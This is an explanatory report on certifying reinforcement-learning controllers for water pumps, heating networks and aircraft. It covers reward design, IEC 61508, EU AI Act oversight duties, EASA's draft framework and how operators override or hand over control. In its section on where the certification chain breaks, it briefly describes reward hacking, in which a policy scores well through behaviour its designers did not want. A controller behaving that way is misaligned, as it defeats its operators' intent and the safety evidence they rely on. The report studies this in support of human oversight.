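# Human override, traceability and reward requirements for reinforcement-learning controllers in safety-critical systems

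## What is a learned controller, and why do ordinary safety rules fit it badly?

A learned controller is a control program whose rule for choosing actions came from training rather than from an engineer. This report covers controllers trained by reinforcement learning (RL), in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward and adjusts itself to collect more reward over time. Researchers have trained such controllers for equipment such as water pumps, heating networks and aircraft. Getting permission to use them is harder, because safety rules for machinery assume that someone specified what the program should do before writing it. *A Survey on Reinforcement Learning in Aviation Applications* (Razzaghi, Tabrizian and colleagues, 2022) lists certification among the gaps that limit RL's use in safety-critical applications such as collision avoidance.

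### A controller for water pumps

Hajgató, Paál and Gyires-Tóth (2020), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Real-Time Optimization of Pumps in Water Distribution Systems*, trained a controller to set pump speeds in two simulated water networks. At each step the controller receives the *state*, which is the pressures at the network's junctions and the current pump speeds. It then picks an *action*, which is to raise or lower one pump's speed or leave all speeds unchanged. A hydraulic simulator calculates the new pressures, a formula scores the result, and the controller receives a *reward* based on that score. The *policy* is the trained rule, here a neural network, that maps what the controller observes to the action it takes.

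Designers specify what they want a controller to achieve through a scoring formula, or reward function. Hajgató and colleagues built theirs on three quantities, each with a maximum of 1: the share of junctions whose pressure lies in an acceptable band, the efficiency of the pumps relative to their theoretical peak, and the degree to which the pumps meet demand without water flowing into or out of the tanks. They weighted these 8/16, 5/16 and 3/16, and they state that they chose the weights arbitrarily. With these weights, if a tenth of the junctions drop out of the pressure band, the score falls by 0.05, and a rise of 0.16 in relative pump efficiency fully offsets the loss. A water company might well reject that trade-off if it were stated explicitly.

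Training does not maximise the next reward alone. It maximises the expected *return*, the sum of all later rewards, with distant ones counting for less:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots = \sum_{k=t+1}^{T} \gamma^{\,k-t-1} R_k$$

Here $R_k$ is the reward at step $k$, $T$ is the last step, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how far ahead the controller plans. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) describes a factory heating network whose learned controller acts every three minutes, or 480 times a day. If $\gamma$ were 0.99, a fairly common value, a saving made this time tomorrow would count for less than 1% of the same saving made now. Yet electricity prices follow a daily cycle, which heat storage is meant to exploit. The controller's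 developers used an automatic search to choose the discount factor.

Most reinforcement-learning terms have equivalents in control engineering. Sherifi (2024), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Systems for Safety Critical Applications in Aerospace*, lists them: the policy is the controller, the environment is the plant, the action is the manipulated variable, and the reward takes the place of the error or cost function. A learned controller differs from a conventional one in where its control rule comes from.

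The simplest conventional rule, hysteresis, starts the pump when the tank's level falls below one threshold and stops it when the level rises above a higher one. For continuous adjustment, engineers use a PID controller, which measures the gap between the actual and target pressure. It sets the pump speed by adding the current gap, its accumulated total and its rate of change, each multiplied by a fixed number. Both rules are short enough to write on one page. Lademann and colleagues consider this kind of control robust but limited when the system is complex and its objectives conflict.

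Model-predictive control plans ahead using a model, limits and an objective that people wrote. *A Robust Predictive Control Method for Pump Scheduling in Water Distribution Networks* (Ürkmez, Kallesøe and colleagues, 2025) describes such a controller, designed for a model of the network in Randers, a medium-sized Danish town. The controller contains an equation that predicts tank levels from current levels, pump flows and expected demand, a list of hard limits on tank levels and pump flows, and a cost to minimize, which is the electricity bill. At every step, it looks for the cheapest plan that respects the limits over a fixed horizon, applies the first move, and repeats the calculation with new measurements. The limits must hold for every disturbance within stated bounds, which the researchers took from simulations and demand records. The guarantee does not cover disturbances outside those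 bounds, but the bounds are explicit numbers that engineers can challenge if they think they are too tight.

An RL policy contains no such list. A limit on the tank level typically enters training as a penalty in the reward, where it is traded off against everything else the reward measures. *Degradation-Aware Pumping Control of Variable-Speed Pumped Storage via Residual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that even training methods built around constraints improve compliance on average without certifying the worst case. However, the trained policy is fast and needs little input. The one that Hajgató and colleagues trained reached more than 98% of the efficiency of the best conventional optimiser in about half the time, and in service it would need only measurements, not a hydraulic simulation.

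### Who moves the valve

How much this matters for safety depends on how much authority the policy has. A policy with the least authority only advises. *Hybrid Reinforcement Learning for Optimizing Pump Sustainability in Real-World Water Distribution Networks* (2023) describes a system that recommends pump settings to operators, who introduce them gradually alongside their normal routine. Advisory systems can later be given direct control. Hemmadi (2025), in *The very boring ways AI is actually changing the world*, reports that engineers in chemical and pharmaceutical plants consult AI software from the Toronto firm Basetwo for temperature and pressure settings, and that the firm is working on letting the software control the equipment directly.

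A policy can also set targets for conventional controllers to meet. In the factory heating network, the policy switches two combined heat and power units and a boiler on or off, chooses their temperature settings, and charges or discharges a heat store, while the existing industrial controller still operates the pumps and valves. If the temperature in the buffer tank leaves the permitted range (45 to 85 °C when the factory is in production), the old rule-based control takes over until the temperature returns. The water treatment plant in Drayton Valley, an Alberta town of about 8,000, seems to use a similar arrangement. Hemmadi describes software there from the Edmonton company RLCore that continually adjusts chemical doses and how often the filters are washed, within ranges that the operators set. According to *How do we ensure AI makes safe choices?* (2025), an article from the Alberta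 Machine Intelligence Institute (Amii), the company agrees hard limits with plant operators before any controller goes live.

At one extreme, the policy controls the actuators directly. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated delivery vehicle whose policy sets the speed of the left and right wheels at every step. Because nothing sits between the policy and the wheels, every safety requirement on the vehicle becomes a requirement on the policy. If the policy handled only the steering, fewer of the vehicle's requirements would apply to it.

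Controllers also differ in whether they change over time. A *frozen policy* stays the same once it is in service. Other policies keep learning from the plant they run, and learning by trial and error includes trying actions that may turn out badly. Sherifi notes that on an aircraft this could endanger the people on board. The argument for accepting some of that risk is that plants themselves change. In *Dynamics Models for Offline Hyperparameter Selection in Real-World RL*, Coblin, Wang and colleagues (2026) worked with two years of data from 480 sensor channels on a pilot unit at the Drayton Valley plant, and they list rainfall, temperature, filter condition and sensor drift among the things that alter its behaviour. They had no simulator, and safety limited what they could try on the plant, so their program only predicted sensor readings and did not control anything. In June 2026 RLCore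 announced a commercial "continual learning" layer that works alongside a plant's existing controls, and it advertises that the layer adapts to seasons and equipment wear without manual retuning.

*Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, warns that continuous improvement undermines earlier verification because the controller's behaviour drifts away from what engineers tested. Freezing the policy avoids this drift, but only while the plant stays the same. Lademann and colleagues expect that new equipment or energy tariffs may require retraining. A retrained policy is a different program, so engineers must collect new safety evidence for it.

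### How conventional functional safety works

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on equipment responding correctly to its inputs. The general international standard for it is IEC 61508, and IEC (2022), the commission behind the standard, illustrates the method with a pressure vessel. Engineers first identify the hazard, here a rupture. They then ask how often an accident of that severity would happen without protection and how often society would tolerate it. The ratio of the two frequencies is the risk reduction that a safety function must provide. For example, a reduction factor of 80 turns one death every 10 years into one every 800 years. The standard sorts these factors into four safety integrity levels, from level 1 (more than 10 and up to 100) to level 4 (more than 10,000 and up to 100,000).

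This leads to a requirement that anyone can check: a relief valve must open within 2 seconds of the vessel reaching 2.6 bar, and the function as a whole must cut the risk by a factor of 150. The purpose of such a function is to reach or keep a *safe state*, in which the equipment can remain without causing harm. Switching the equipment off does not always achieve this, since stopping every pump in a water network cuts off the town's supply, and an aircraft cannot stop in mid-air.

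Software engineers then turn the requirement into code. Under DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, they split system requirements into high-level and low-level ones, write code for each, and trace every requirement to code and every line of code back to a requirement. They test against the requirements and measure structural coverage, which is how much of the program's structure the tests ran. If no test reaches a piece of code, a requirement may be missing, or the code may be dead or perform a function nobody intended. This evidence can go into a *safety case*, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

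Specification tends to be the weakest stage in developing a control system. IEC cites a British study of 34 incidents involving control systems in process plants and machinery, which attributed 44% of the failures primarily to the specification and 15% to design and implementation. The sample is small, but the finding is directly relevant to RL, which replaces the written specification of behaviour with a reward function.

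Not every controller has to go through the whole chain. Under IEC 61508, engineers may assume that the ordinary control system can fail, claim no better than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours (about eleven years) for it, and rely on a separate safety function. ISO/IEC's report similarly distinguishes AI inside a safety function from a non-AI safety function that guards AI-controlled equipment. A learned controller guarded in the second way can skip much of the chain, provided that the separate function can detect the danger in time to bring the equipment to a safe state.

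### Where the chain breaks

If safety does depend on the learned controller, engineers have to check a short program that multiplies the inputs by stored numbers (the weights), adds up the results and repeats. The weights determine the controller's behaviour, but no weight corresponds to a requirement such as "open the valve at 2.6 bar". Sherifi lists layers, neurons and weights among the things that engineers cannot trace to specific requirements. Structural coverage, which measures how much of the code the tests run, is also a poor check. In a simple network a single test input runs practically every line, so a developer can report full coverage after one test and still know almost nothing about what the controller will do with the next input.

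The training scenarios and the reward determine the values of the controller's weights. ISO/IEC's report identifies the lack of a specification fixed in advance as a basic problem for verification, and it warns that a model trained on data that omit important cases will be wrong about them. RL training data usually come from a simulator, so the simulator becomes part of the safety argument. Imrie and colleagues require that it reproduce the real dynamics and cover the operating environment. This is hard even in a research factory. The developers of the heating controller calibrated their simulator against measurements and matched electrical energy to within 6% and gas to within 5% over two days. However, several of the fitted parameters ended up at the edge of their permitted range, which suggests that something in the model or the measurements was still wrong. In operation the controller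 ran stably but performed much worse than in simulation.

Designers have just as much choice over the reward. Hajgató and colleagues penalised any flow into or out of the tanks. The Randers controller's cost function includes electricity prices, so it scores better by filling tanks when power is cheap. *Gym4ReaL* (Salaorni, De Paola and colleagues, 2025), a set of simulated test problems, rewards a pump controller for meeting demand and avoiding overflow, and leaves out energy. These are all defensible choices for one kind of plant, but a policy trained on any of them could look faulty to someone who had another in mind. A policy may also score well through behaviour its designers did not want, which researchers call reward hacking. A reviewer would not find a bug in the code in any of these cases.

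The pressure-vessel requirement concerns a single response to a single reading, but Imrie and colleagues argue that for RL it is hard to call an individual pair of state and action safe or unsafe, and that assessors should analyse sequences of steps instead. Their vehicle must not spend more than 20 steps in zones that could damage its cargo, so the twenty-first step breaks the rule only because of the twenty before it. Similarly, the heating network's heat and power units wear out early if the controller keeps switching them on and off, although each switch is harmless alone. Its developers therefore blocked any action that would end a run before three hours were up. Conventional controllers can also fail over time, and a badly tuned PID loop can oscillate until something breaks. But a control engineer with a reasonable model of the plant can usually calculate from three gains whether that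 will happen, while there is no comparably simple calculation for a large neural network.

Standards bodies are starting to acknowledge the misfit. BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, the draft third edition of IEC 61508's first part, sorts AI software into three technology classes. It covers class I algorithms as they stand, but class II algorithms only in combination with extra requirements from a separate specification. For class III, it applies the safety integrity levels to the hardware that runs the algorithm but not to the algorithm itself. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* page gives early 2027 as the expected publication date, and until then the second edition applies.

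Regulators and engineers make three demands of a learned controller, each addressing one of these problems. Because nobody can point to the line of code that fulfils a requirement, they ask for *traceability* and *explainability*. Traceability means linking each requirement to the design and test evidence that meets it, and each action in service to the inputs and software version that produced it. A declared range of operating conditions, the operational design domain, partly replaces line-by-line tracing. Explainability means being able to give a particular person enough correct information about why the controller acted as it did. Because the controller's behaviour depends on training, they also ask for *reward alignment*, the degree to which maximising the written reward produces the behaviour people require. If the reward serves as a specification, someone has to check it as one. And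 because a fault can build up over many individually harmless actions, they ask for *human override*, a person's ability to reject, replace or stop the controller's actions while it is running. For example, an operator who notices the tank draining can interrupt the sequence before the town runs out of water.

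## What do laws and regulators require before such a controller may be used?

Existing laws cover human override in much more detail than explanation, and they barely cover the reward. The broadest, the European Union's AI Act of 2024, applies to all industries, but its duties for high-risk systems start to apply only in December 2027. European aviation regulators have gone furthest in addressing RL by name, though so far only in draft guidance.

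### Which controllers count as high-risk

The AI Act reserves its heaviest duties for AI systems it classifies as high-risk. Examples on the European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, include safety components of critical infrastructure whose failure could put people's lives and health at risk, and safety components of products, such as AI used in robot-assisted surgery.

For infrastructure, Annex III of the Act lists safety components used in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure and road traffic, and in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. A system is also high-risk if it is a product covered by one of the EU laws in Annex I, or a safety component of one, and that law requires an assessment by an independent body. The Annex I laws include those on lifts, pressure equipment, gas appliances and medical devices. Chemical plants do not appear in Annex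 III, so a learned controller in one would normally become high-risk only through the equipment it protects, such as a pressure vessel.

The definition of a safety component is therefore important. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the "Digital Omnibus on AI", rewrote it. A component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or if its failure or malfunction endangers them. According to the preamble, a system has no safety function if its provider (the company that develops it) intends it solely for purposes such as performance optimisation, service efficiency or automation.

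Controllers for pumps and heating networks mostly exist to save energy, so the preamble alone would exclude nearly all of them. But the definition also covers components whose malfunction endangers people, whatever their purpose. Whether a controller is covered therefore depends on whether other safeguards would protect people if it malfunctioned. In the factory heating network that Lademann and colleagues studied, rule-based control takes over whenever the buffer tank leaves its permitted temperature range. If that safeguard works, a bad policy wastes gas but endangers nobody. It would be much harder for a provider to argue that a pump controller falls outside the definition if it could drain a town's tank and no safeguard would stop it.

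The AI Act's original preamble describes safety components of infrastructure as systems that directly protect the infrastructure or people but that the infrastructure does not need in order to function. It gives water-pressure monitoring as an example. On that reading, a pressure monitor is a safety component, but the program that runs the pumps may not be, however much harm it could do. *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, a client memo from the law firm Paul, Weiss, reports that the Commission has issued draft guidelines on classification. Providers of such controllers will need the final version to know how their systems are classified.

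### What the AI Act requires

Articles 9 to 15 set the requirements for high-risk systems. They cover risk management, data quality, technical documentation, automatic logs, information for users, human oversight, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Article 14, on human oversight, contains the rules on override. Providers must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to:

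- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for anomalies and unexpected performance;
- stay aware of the tendency to rely on its output too readily (automation bias);
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

The stop function has to halt the AI system, but not necessarily the plant. An operator could stop a learned pump controller and leave the pumps running on their old level switches, which matters wherever switching everything off is the more dangerous choice. The Act requires these abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate", and Article 14 does not specify how quickly a person must be able to react. An assessor could therefore accept quite different designs for a heat store, which cools over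 hours, and for a grid controller that acts within a second.

Part of the duty falls on the organisation that uses the controller, which the Act calls the deployer. Article 26 requires it to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A rule that night-shift staff must phone a manager before pressing the stop button would be hard to reconcile with this requirement.

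The duties to explain are looser. Article 13 requires enough transparency for deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately. A display of the tank level that the controller predicts for an hour ahead might satisfy this without revealing how the neural network works internally. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on high-risk AI, but it doesn't cover critical infrastructure.

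The Act does not ban learning in service either, but Article 15 obliges providers of systems that keep learning to limit feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. A controller's outputs always influence its later inputs. For example, the pump speed it chooses now determines the tank level it reads next. The provision seems to have been drafted with other kinds of AI in mind, and it leaves open how a provider should tell a harmful loop from ordinary control.

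### When the duties apply

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The original Act set their start at 2 August 2026 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2027 for Annex I products. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025. The Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, moved the dates to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses, such as a learned safety component in a waterworks, and 2 August 2028 for Annex I products, such as one in a lift.

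The European Union cites late technical standards as a main reason for the delay. Article 14 uses general terms, and engineers need standards to turn them into testable requirements. A provider that follows an official standard is also legally presumed to comply. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, records that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still developing the rest. So no official standard yet defines an adequate stop function.

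Systems already on the market before these dates stay exempt until their design changes significantly, and providers may keep selling units of the same type and model. A frozen policy could therefore stay exempt for years. The provision on existing systems does not mention retraining, so a provider could argue that new weights in an otherwise identical controller leave the design unchanged. That argument is weak from a safety point of view, because the weights determine what the controller does. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities, which may include some municipal utilities, must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

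### Europe's aviation rules

Most of the AI Act does not apply directly to aircraft. Section B of its Annex I lists industries that have their own safety regimes, including aviation, railways and road vehicles. For high-risk systems in these industries, only the classification rule and a few other articles apply directly. In aviation, the Commission must instead take the Act's requirements "into account" when it adopts new rules. The Omnibus extended this instruction to more parts of EU aviation law but set no deadline for adopting the new rules.

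The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is drafting its requirements, starting with a framework based on who makes the decision. EASA (2026) describes four levels in a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities. At Level 0, AI gathers and analyses information with no link to decision-making. At Level 1, it assists people, who make the decisions. At Level 2, it decides or acts automatically under human oversight. At Level 3, which EASA calls advanced automation, it may run an operation with little or no human intervention in real time.

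mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an unofficial essay on the opening chapters of EASA's latest draft, explains the finer divisions. Level 1A improves what a person perceives, and 1B helps the person choose an action. At Level 2A the system helps a person reach that person's own goal, while at 2B person and machine work as a team towards a shared one. At either, the person keeps full control and can override the system at any moment. At Level 3A the AI has full authority to decide and act, but a person at a distance can step in after an alert. At 3B no person takes part.

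Under this scheme, a program that recommends pump settings to operators would be Level 1B if it were used in an aircraft. A learned autopilot that moves the control surfaces while a pilot supervises would be Level 2. The same trained network could be at either level, because the level depends on who acts on its output.

EASA's draft rules for AI do not yet cover RL. EASA published the draft, a notice of proposed amendment numbered NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025 and presents it as a response to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The draft covers Levels 1 and 2. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that it applies to programs that learn from labelled examples (supervised learning) or find patterns in unlabelled data (unsupervised learning), and that EASA plans to extend it to RL later.

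EASA plans a second notice in 2026 to fit this general framework into the rules for each part of aviation. The regulations it lists for amendment range from aircrew and air traffic controller licensing to aerodromes. Ryan (2026) reported on 10 September, in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, that comments on the first notice had closed in March and that EASA had not yet responded to them or published the second notice.

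EASA (2026) published Proposed Issue 03 of its Concept Paper on AI on 3 June 2026 and invited comments until 12 August. The draft adds RL to the framework, along with Level 3 and symbolic AI, which reasons from an explicit store of knowledge. The draft is not binding. EASA described the preceding Issue 02 as not yet "definitive or detailed guidance", and mefby quotes the same words from Issue 03.

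Developers still have reason to follow the concept papers. When existing rules do not cover a new aircraft feature, a regulator can write special conditions for that project, and EASA reports that it already applies its first two AI concept papers in this way. Britain's Civil Aviation Authority draws on the same framework, and its *UK Special Condition Trustworthiness of Machine Learning Based Systems* treats the current certification specifications for light aeroplanes as inadequate for machine-learning systems.

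EASA also explains in *Navigating the Runway*, an article from the aviation-training publisher Halldale, that it does not currently permit learning during operations in certified environments. Developers have to train offline and release new versions through a controlled, documented process, so an RL controller could qualify only if its policy is frozen. EASA also intends to limit, at first, how critical a function AI may perform. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA expects no approvals at Level 2 or 3A before 2035, and approvals at Level 3B only in 2050. If Mitchell is right, approval of a learned autopilot is about a decade away, even if the technology is ready sooner.

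### Oversight without a pilot

Level 3 is difficult for regulators who must also provide for human oversight. According to mefby, Issue 03 offers two arrangements, which EASA designed to satisfy Article 14. With *remote oversight*, a person intervenes only when the system raises an alert. With *delegated oversight*, an independent "operational oversight system" replaces the human monitor.

Remote oversight can plausibly satisfy Article 14, which does not require anyone to watch continuously or sit beside the equipment. But a remote supervisor who relies on alerts will not be told of a failure that the controller's own checks miss, and one who does get an alert may know little about the minutes before it.

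Delegated oversight is harder to reconcile with Article 14, which requires that "natural persons" be able to oversee the system. A monitoring program is not a natural person, however independent it is. EASA could argue that people exercise judgement in advance by designing the monitor, setting its limits and reviewing its record, but by that standard any well-tested automatic safety device would count as human oversight. In aviation, the Commission only has to take Article 14 into account, which gives EASA some legal room. Article 14 will apply directly to a waterworks, so its supplier could not safely rely on the same reading.

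EASA warns in its conference paper that simply placing a person "in the loop" is not enough. It suggests that regulators ask applicants, among other things, whether the expected human role is realistic in abnormal operations and who remains responsible for a decision under advanced automation.

### The pilots' objection

The European Cockpit Association (ECA), which represents pilots, wants much tighter limits. It told Halldale that human operators must remain the sole decision-makers, and it cautioned against rules that could give AI systems even limited operational authority in safety-critical contexts. It considers "black box" systems, whose inputs, processing and decisions people cannot understand or track, unsuitable for aircraft or air traffic control. It also says that people should not accept less control over a system, or less understanding of it, because it is labelled "AI".

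If regulators adopted the ECA's position on authority, they would have to drop Levels 2 and 3. Its objection to black boxes would also exclude a large neural network that only advises the crew. The argument is sound regardless of pilots' interest in keeping pilots in the cockpit. The ECA points out that an AI system may stop giving answers at the edge of its operational design domain, or invent them without warning the user. A crew that cannot tell when this is happening would struggle to correct it.

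According to mefby's summary of EASA's Issue 03, a learned system has too many possible inputs for anyone to verify every behaviour. EASA therefore aims for bounded and managed uncertainty, and does not claim that engineers can inspect the system's inner workings. Developers declare the conditions in which the system is meant to operate, then show that the training data or scenarios represent those conditions and that the trained model copes with new situations. The declared domain serves as a "proxy" for traceability, because the developer shows that an action took place in conditions for which there is evidence instead of linking it to a written rule.

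Regulators require more evidence when a failure could do more damage. EASA uses the existing assurance levels for aircraft systems and air traffic software, and always requires an initial assessment of safety, security and ethics. For AI-based tools that aviation organisations use, EASA may require no separate qualification if someone fully and independently verifies the outputs. IEC 61508 similarly lets engineers claim little for an ordinary control system and rely on a separate safety function.

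This is a reasonable way to decide whether a controller is safe enough within its domain, but it only partly addresses the pilots' concern. An action can be wrong even when every condition is within its declared range, and knowing that the conditions were in range does not tell a crew why the nose has just pitched up. EASA also asks for explanations, with different ones for crews and engineers. mefby also describes a "net safety benefit" rule, under which an applicant who demonstrates that AI makes operations safer overall could have the required assurance level lowered by one step, though never for the most catastrophic failures. The ECA is unlikely to welcome this rule, since it would allow good results to partly substitute for assurance.

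### Detailed requirements from Delft

*Certification of Reinforcement Learning Applications for Air Transport Operations* (Ribeiro, Tseremoglou and Santos, 2024), from Delft University of Technology, proposes much more specific rules for RL. It sorts applications into four classes by the worst foreseeable outcome and the authority of the RL system. Class D covers minor consequences and class A catastrophic ones. An applicant would have to meet the requirements for its own class and all less severe classes.

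The requirements cover the algorithm, the training environment, the policy's actions, the aircraft or other equipment it controls, the hazards, and later updates. For the training environment, a class D applicant need only declare that training fairly represented real conditions. A class A applicant must train the policy in safe real operation or in a high-fidelity simulator, and must identify and test every possible range of uncertainty and disturbance.

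Engineers map which action the policy takes in each state, then analyse whole sequences of actions. Ribeiro and colleagues want the sequences analysed because an RL policy may pass through a temporarily "bad" state to reach a good one. Applicants in classes A and B must show that their policy does not pass through such states. Class A applicants also need safeguards that recognise undesirable actions, and a plan for what happens next. They must certify the policy again from the beginning after any change.

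Some of this looks unworkable as written. In classes A and B, a policy based on a neural network may be used only for combinations of state and action that engineers have already tested. A policy that reads ten sensors, each rounded to 100 values, can face $100^{10} = 10^{20}$ different states. A simulator that checked a million states per second would need about three million years to check them all. Engineers would have to accept states close enough to tested ones, and the proposal does not define how close that is. Ribeiro and colleagues present the framework as a first version and had not yet tried it on an application nearing use.

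### Machines, cars and insulin pumps

Outside aviation, rules for controllers differ mostly in what they require people to do. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) on machinery replaces a 2006 directive and applies from January 2027. Under it, a control system with "self-evolving behaviour" must not make the machine act beyond its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe. Where relevant, the machine must also communicate to operators what it is going to do and why. This explanation requirement is stricter than anything in Article 14. It fits RL poorly because a typical policy picks one action at a time and contains no explicit plan to report. It is also unclear how far "self-evolving" covers a frozen policy.

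The Omnibus moved machinery into Section B of the AI Act's Annex I, alongside aviation. According to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, an explainer from the French workplace-safety body EUROGIP, manufacturers will not, in principle, need separate assessments of a safety component under the AI Act and of the whole machine under machinery law. The Commission must now write AI requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. The instructions to the Commission are firmer than for aircraft, because the new text must ensure that the AI Act's relevant requirements "are reflected", with a consistent level of protection.

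Since 2021, UN Regulation No. 157 has covered automated lane keeping, in which a car steers and brakes by itself on certain roads. The driver must be able to override the system by steering or braking. The system must ask the driver to take over when it approaches its limits, and if the driver does not respond, it must stop the car or otherwise reduce the risk. These rules concern the car's behaviour, so they apply equally to hand-written and trained software. UN working groups have since drafted a wider regulation for automated driving that would require the manufacturer to present a safety case.

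The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that adjusts insulin doses from glucose readings. Makers must supply clinical data, test the device with users, and show that therapy stays safe if the connection between sensor, software and pump fails. The device must also record critical events. A safe fallback matters more here than a stop button because the patient is the person in charge and may be asleep.

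For AI-enabled devices in general, the FDA also accepts change control plans, in which a manufacturer describes future modifications and how it will test them. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. A retrained dosing policy could therefore reach patients without the complete recertification that Ribeiro and colleagues want for class A.

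In its 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) bases its approach on whether a system is *learned* AI, which includes frozen policies, or *learning* AI, which continues to change in operation. The roadmap is a plan for developing methods and creates no duties for applicants. EASA has reached a similar position by excluding learning in service for now.

### What the rules leave out

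| Text | Override | Explanation | Reward | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | People can override the system or stop it in a safe state | Users can interpret the output | Provider documents what the system optimises for | Binding; high-risk duties start in December 2027 and August 2028 |
| EASA, NPA 2025-07 | Human oversight at Levels 1 and 2 | Fitted to the user | None; RL left for later | Draft rules |
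| EASA, Issue 03 | Adds remote and delegated oversight at Level 3 | Separate kinds for crews and engineers | RL in scope; no reward rule in EASA's announcement | Draft guidance |
| EU Machinery Regulation | People can correct the machine at all times | What the machine will do and why | None | Binding; applies from January 2027, AI additions by August 2028 |
| UN Regulation No. 157 | Driver can steer or brake | System status shown to the driver | None | Binding in countries that apply it |
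| FDA rules on insulin dosing | Safe therapy if connections fail | Instructions for users | None | Binding |
| FAA roadmap | No specific rule | No specific rule | None | Plan |
| Ribeiro and colleagues | Safeguards restrict the policy in the higher classes | Complete for small problems, partial for neural networks | None | Academic proposal |

No binding text in the table sets a standard for the reward. The AI Act comes closest. Under Annex IV, providers' technical documentation must state what the system is designed to optimise for and explain their key design choices. This should bring the reward function into the file that an assessor reads, but no provision requires the reward to match what people want.

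Issue 03 is EASA's first concept paper to cover RL, so a requirement on the reward would most naturally appear there. Neither EASA's announcement nor mefby's summary of the opening chapters mentions one, and any such objective in the paper is draft guidance for now. Ribeiro and colleagues also leave the reward out of all their requirement tables.

Regulators can judge a controller by its behaviour without examining its reward, as the UN rules do for cars. This would be enough if tests caught every dangerous behaviour, but they cover only some of the situations a controller will meet. In the others, its behaviour depends heavily on what the reward encouraged during training. If the water-pump controller that Hajgató and colleagues trained were a high-risk system, Annex IV would require them to document a rationale for their arbitrary reward weights. An assessor might well ask for a better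 rationale, but the Act gives no criteria for judging it.

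## When can a person take over in time?

A person can take over in time if they can notice the problem, decide what to do and act, and the equipment can respond, before the hazard develops. People often have minutes to do this in a waterworks, a few seconds on a road, and no usable time in some electrical and plasma processes. Some forms of override also take much more of the operator's time than others.

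### Forms of override

The slowest form of human control is approval. The controller recommends an action, and the equipment keeps its present settings until a person accepts the recommendation. Mussi, Metelli and colleagues (2025) call this "management by consent" in *Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Network Infrastructures*. The operator needs to see the proposed action, its expected effect and how long the recommendation stays valid. Designers have to make sure the present settings are tolerable, because they stay in force if the operator doesn't respond.

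With a veto, the controller announces an action and carries it out unless someone rejects it within a set time, such as 30 seconds, so the operator needs to see a countdown as well as the proposed action. *Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Retzlaff, Das and colleagues, 2024) recommends that explanations during operation be fast, concise and unobtrusive, and that they convey what the controller intends to do and how uncertain it is. After a veto, the equipment holds the last command that nobody rejected. The software also has to stop proposing the same action at every step, or the operator will have to keep rejecting it.

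An operator can also change the controller's targets or limits while it runs, for example by raising a tank's minimum level from 2 metres to 2.5. Mussi and colleagues describe one railway arrangement in which software reschedules the trains by itself and supervisors adjust its priorities and delay thresholds. The operator has to see the current limits and how close the plant is to them. After a change, the equipment keeps running under the new limits. A frozen policy responds properly to a new target only if the target was one of its inputs and varied during training. Otherwise, engineers have to enforce the limit outside the policy.

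After a switch to manual or conventional control, the equipment follows the person or the old control program instead of the learned controller. The display has to show which controller is active, what command the actuator is receiving and where the process is heading.

An emergency stop requires the least from the person, who only has to notice that something is wrong. The stop signal should bypass the learned controller on its way to the actuators, and the equipment then goes to a state that engineers chose beforehand.

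### Handing over without a jump

Suppose a learned controller is running a pump at 70% of full speed when an operator switches to the old PID controller, which has been calculating in the background and would have chosen 40%. If the pump drops to 40% at once, the pressure surge could damage the pipes. To avoid this, engineers make the standby controller track the live command. In symbols, the PID rule is

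$$u = K_p e + I + K_d \frac{de}{dt}$$

where $e$ is the shortfall in pressure, $I$ the accumulated term, and $K_p$ and $K_d$ fixed gains. At the moment of the switch, the software sets

$$I = u_{\text{now}} - K_p e - K_d \frac{de}{dt}$$

so that the new output equals the old one. If the pressure is steady at 0.2 bar below target and $K_p$ is 50 percentage points per bar, the first term contributes 10 points. The software therefore sets $I$ to 60, the total is 70%, and the PID controller adjusts the speed gradually from there. For a switch to manual, the operator's speed setting simply starts at 70%.

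A smooth transfer preserves the learned controller's last command, even when that command is bad. If the controller has just opened a filling valve fully and the tank is about to overflow, the operator wants the command to change abruptly. An emergency stop should therefore skip the tracking.

The state in which an override leaves the equipment also matters. Gill-Lakhowal (2026) points out in *Physical AI Safety*, an article on industrial robots, that stopping a physical action midway can create new risks. In a chemical reactor halfway through a reaction that releases heat, cutting all power would stop the cooling and the stirrer, and the reaction could run out of control. It is safer to shut off the feed and keep cooling and stirring. During filling, before the reaction starts, simply stopping everything may be fine. Nobody can work this out in the seconds after pressing a button, so engineers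 have to choose a safe state for each phase in advance. Article 14 of the AI Act requires a halt in a safe state but leaves the choice of that state to them.

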